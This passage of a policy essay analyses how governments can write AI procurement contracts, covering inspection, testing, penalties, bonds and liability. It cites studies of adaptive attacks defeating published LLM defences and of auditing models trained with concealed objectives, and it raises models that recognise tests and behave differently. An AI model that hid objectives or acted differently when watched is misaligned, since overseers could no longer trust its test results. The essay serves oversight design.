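The success of either proposal would depend on which safety properties a government chose to reward. An inspector can check some properties directly, such as who can open a model's files, whether the system encrypts its traffic, and whether it keeps logs. The Defense Department is moving toward requirements of this kind. Congress has told it to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to add the framework to its existing assessments of contractors, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026). MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted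 Software Development* reports that the department's software teams must also record which AI models and versions they use, and may use only services that officials can audit and monitor.

An inspector with access to the developer's computers can also confirm the model version by computing a digital fingerprint of the model file, which changes if any part of the file changes. A customer who only receives answers over the internet has to rely instead on the statistical tests for swapped models.

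Engineers can prove some safety properties mathematically. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the core of a small operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, always behaves as its specification requires. A developer could use such a component to keep an AI system from opening files without permission. But the project took about 20 person-years, and a proof covers only what the specification describes. Nobody has fully specified what counts as a harmful answer, so nobody can prove that a large language model will never give one.

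Some duties in the GSA's clause are harder to inspect than they appear. The contractor must delete government data when the contract ends and may not train other models on it without permission. An inspector can confirm that a file is gone from one server but cannot easily rule out a copy elsewhere.

Tests can estimate other properties, including how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary use. If an agency reviews 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no serious error, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 1%. The estimate applies only to cases like those in the sample, so it does not cover new tasks or deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

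Resistance to attack is harder to estimate because attackers adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences for language models. Most of the defences' designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Tests against known attacks can therefore rule out weak products, but a good score is poor evidence that a determined attacker will fail.

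No current method can establish that a model has no hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. This is good evidence that deep access helps. But the researchers had planted an objective for the teams to find. A team that finds nothing in a commercial model cannot tell whether the model has no hidden objective or the team missed it.

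A buyer also cannot establish how a model behaves outside tests if the model might recognise when it is being tested. A clean record cannot show that the model will not cause a very rare disaster. Logging can reduce the first problem. If the buyer pays for the system to log every action in real use, inspectors can count violations directly, which gives the buyer evidence about properties that no test before delivery could measure.

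### How much money has to be at stake

Even a property that inspectors can examine needs enough money behind it. Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, study a buyer that combines payments with a limited budget for random inspections. A simplified version shows what is involved. Suppose a supplier can save $2 million by skipping a safeguard, and loses its payment, P, if an inspector catches it. Let s be the share of deliveries that the buyer inspects and d the chance that an inspection detects the omission. By skipping the safeguard, the supplier gains $2 million and loses s × d × P on average. It has reason to install the safeguard only if

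P ≥ $2 million / (s × d)

If the buyer inspects every delivery and an inspection detects the omission a quarter of the time, P must be at least $8 million.

| Chance of detection per inspection | Payment needed, every delivery inspected | Payment needed, half inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 million | $4 million |
| 50% | $4 million | $8 million |
| 25% | $8 million | $16 million |
| 5% | $40 million | $80 million |
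| 1% | $200 million | $400 million |
| 0% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

This payment can be the price itself rather than a bonus. If the delivery costs $10 million to produce and the buyer pays $11 million, threatening to withhold the whole price is already enough. With $20 million at stake, the buyer could inspect only 40% of deliveries. Fallah and Jordan find the same trade-off in their fuller model, where the buyer inspects less often and pays the supplier more as inspections become more expensive.

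A smaller contract is harder. If the delivery costs $5 million including the safeguard, a price of $8 million is $3 million more than the supplier's costs. The buyer can avoid this by paying $5 million and asking for a $3 million bond, a deposit that the supplier gets back unless an inspector catches it cheating. The supplier then has $8 million to lose. But a small company may not be able to raise the money, and any company will worry that the buyer will keep the bond unfairly.

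Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly fail an honest supplier 5% of the time, installing the safeguard lowers the chance of losing the payment from 25% to 5%, so P has to be at least $2 million/0.20, or $10 million. The honest supplier then loses $500,000 on average and will want a higher price to cover it. If the inspection fails honest and dishonest suppliers equally often, no payment, however large, gives the supplier a reason to comply.

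Repeating an inspection helps when each one has an independent chance of finding the omission. Four inspections that each detect it 25% of the time will together detect it 68% of the time, which lowers the required payment to $2.9 million. Repetition does not help if the method cannot detect the omission at all, as when a model recognises every test.

The penalties in the GSA's clause may be too small for some orders. Will reports that if an order is terminated for cause, the clause caps the contractor's liability for the cost of shutting down the system at 25% of the order. Suppose an order is worth $4 million and the agency has not yet paid any of it. Leaving aside other damages, the contractor can lose at most $5 million: the $4 million payment plus $1 million in shutdown costs. If the chance of detection is again 25%, skipping the safeguard saves the contractor $2 million and costs it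 $1.25 million on average. Lost future business and the False Claims Act could make up the difference, but only if the contractor thinks it is likely to be caught.

### Contract terms for each property

A buyer can use these calculations to choose terms according to the evidence available:

| Property | Best available evidence | Suitable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption, logging, access controls, model version | Direct inspection | Fixed specification and price, with payment withheld until the system passes |
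| Errors in ordinary use | Review of a random sample of real cases | Part of the price withheld, with a deduction for each error |
| Resistance to attack | Testers who adapt their methods | Minimum standard, undisclosed tests, and duty to fix what testers find |
| Absence of hidden aims, conduct outside tests | Examination of the model, its training and its logs | Access rights and no bonus |
| Very low risk of disaster | Indirect evidence about precautions | Bond, liability, right to suspend use, and no bonus |

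A sliding bonus gains the buyer little when a system either meets a requirement or doesn't. A developer that keeps the required logs, for example, should not earn extra for keeping ten times as many. The buyer should specify what it needs and put enough money at risk to make violations unprofitable for the developer, given the likely chance of detection.

Payment can vary with the error rate because small changes in the rate matter. Suppose an agency uses a model to summarise 100,000 benefit claims a year, and each serious error costs the public $200. At the end of the year, reviewers check a random sample of 1,000 claims. Because they check only one claim in 100, the agency deducts 100 times the harm, or $20,000, from money it has withheld for each serious error they find. A contractor with an error rate of 2% loses $400,000 on average. Halving the rate saves the contractor $200,000 on average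 and spares the public the same amount of harm, so the contractor's incentive to improve matches the public benefit.

Chance would typically change the deduction by about $90,000, which a large contractor can absorb. A constant deduction per error also avoids the temptations that a target creates. The agency must choose the claims itself, or the contractor could improve its error rate by passing the difficult ones to staff. The agency should also base payment on the error level rather than improvement, since a developer that controls the baseline could start with a worse model.

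Because the reviewers use real claims, there is no separate test for the model to detect. Where the buyer does need special tests, such as tests for rare attacks, it should keep them secret until use and replace them afterwards. The GSA's clause partly allows this, since the government decides which factors to assess. An agency can pay independent testers a fee plus a bounty for each new attack that works, because with a bounty alone they would earn nothing when developers had done their work well.

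A buyer should not offer a bonus for the absence of hidden aims, because the developer could earn it by removing visible signs of a problem, which is easier than removing the problem and makes it harder to find. The buyer can instead require that qualified examiners see the model's internal workings, the training records and the logs from real use. M-26-04 advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Examiners could work on the developer's premises so that the weights never leave the site. Access has to be a condition of the contract rather than part of a reward for good results, because a developer with bad results could forgo the reward.

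The buyer should also make reporting an incident cheaper than hiding it. If the penalty for a reported incident is $1 million, and a hidden incident has a 20% chance of being discovered, the penalty for hiding it has to exceed $5 million. An agency could apply this penalty once the 72-hour deadline in the GSA's clause has passed. Requiring developers to search the logs would stop them from avoiding the penalty by staying unaware of incidents.

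Liability is the natural remedy for disasters because it depends on harm rather than a score, but it is limited by what the developer can pay. Suppose a system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, an average of $20 million a year. If the developer can lose at most $5 billion, its average loss is only $5 million a year, so it will not spend $10 million a year on a precaution that would remove the risk. The buyer has to require that precaution in the specification and inspect it, even though nobody can measure how many disasters it prevents.

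### Whether an imperfect indicator is better than none

Supporters of safety rewards can reasonably answer all these difficulties by arguing that customers and investors already pay developers for capability, so a strong incentive remains even if the buyer does nothing. A fixed fee may suit a home builder, but an AI developer on a fixed fee for safety still earns more by moving its researchers to product work. The buyer controls only one of several incentives, but even a noisy reward for safety may partly offset the others.

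The reply is convincing when the rewarded work takes people from product development. Suppose a reward for resisting attacks leads a developer to assign ten more researchers to the problem, each adding one unit of safety. If all ten come from product work, safety improves. If four of them had been looking for hidden aims, where each was worth three times as much to the buyer, the buyer gains 10 units of safety and loses 12. Companies are quite likely to take some people from existing safety teams, who have the right skills. A contract can reduce this risk by requiring a separate budget for safety work that earns no reward, though the developer may then relabel other spending to fill it.

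Rehse and colleagues argue that imperfect measures are good enough if they are robust, and point out that imperfect measures of performance have guided very large investments in AI. But investors can correct their mistakes by watching whether customers use the product and keep paying for it. A government that rewards a developer for the apparent absence of hidden aims has no similar way to correct its mistakes until something goes wrong.

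Arbel asks whether we are better off with his incentives than without them, and argues that they don't rule out any other policy. That is true legally, but officials may relax once a product has a certificate, much as the low injury rate at Texas City drew attention away from the danger of an explosion. A certificate listing the attacks a model resisted, the test date and the version tested is less likely to mislead people than one describing the model as safe.

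An agency can also use an indicator without tying payment to it, for example by inspecting the systems with the worst scores first. A developer would still have some reason to improve its score artificially, because a good score would make an inspection less likely. The agency should therefore also inspect a random sample of systems, including some with the best scores.
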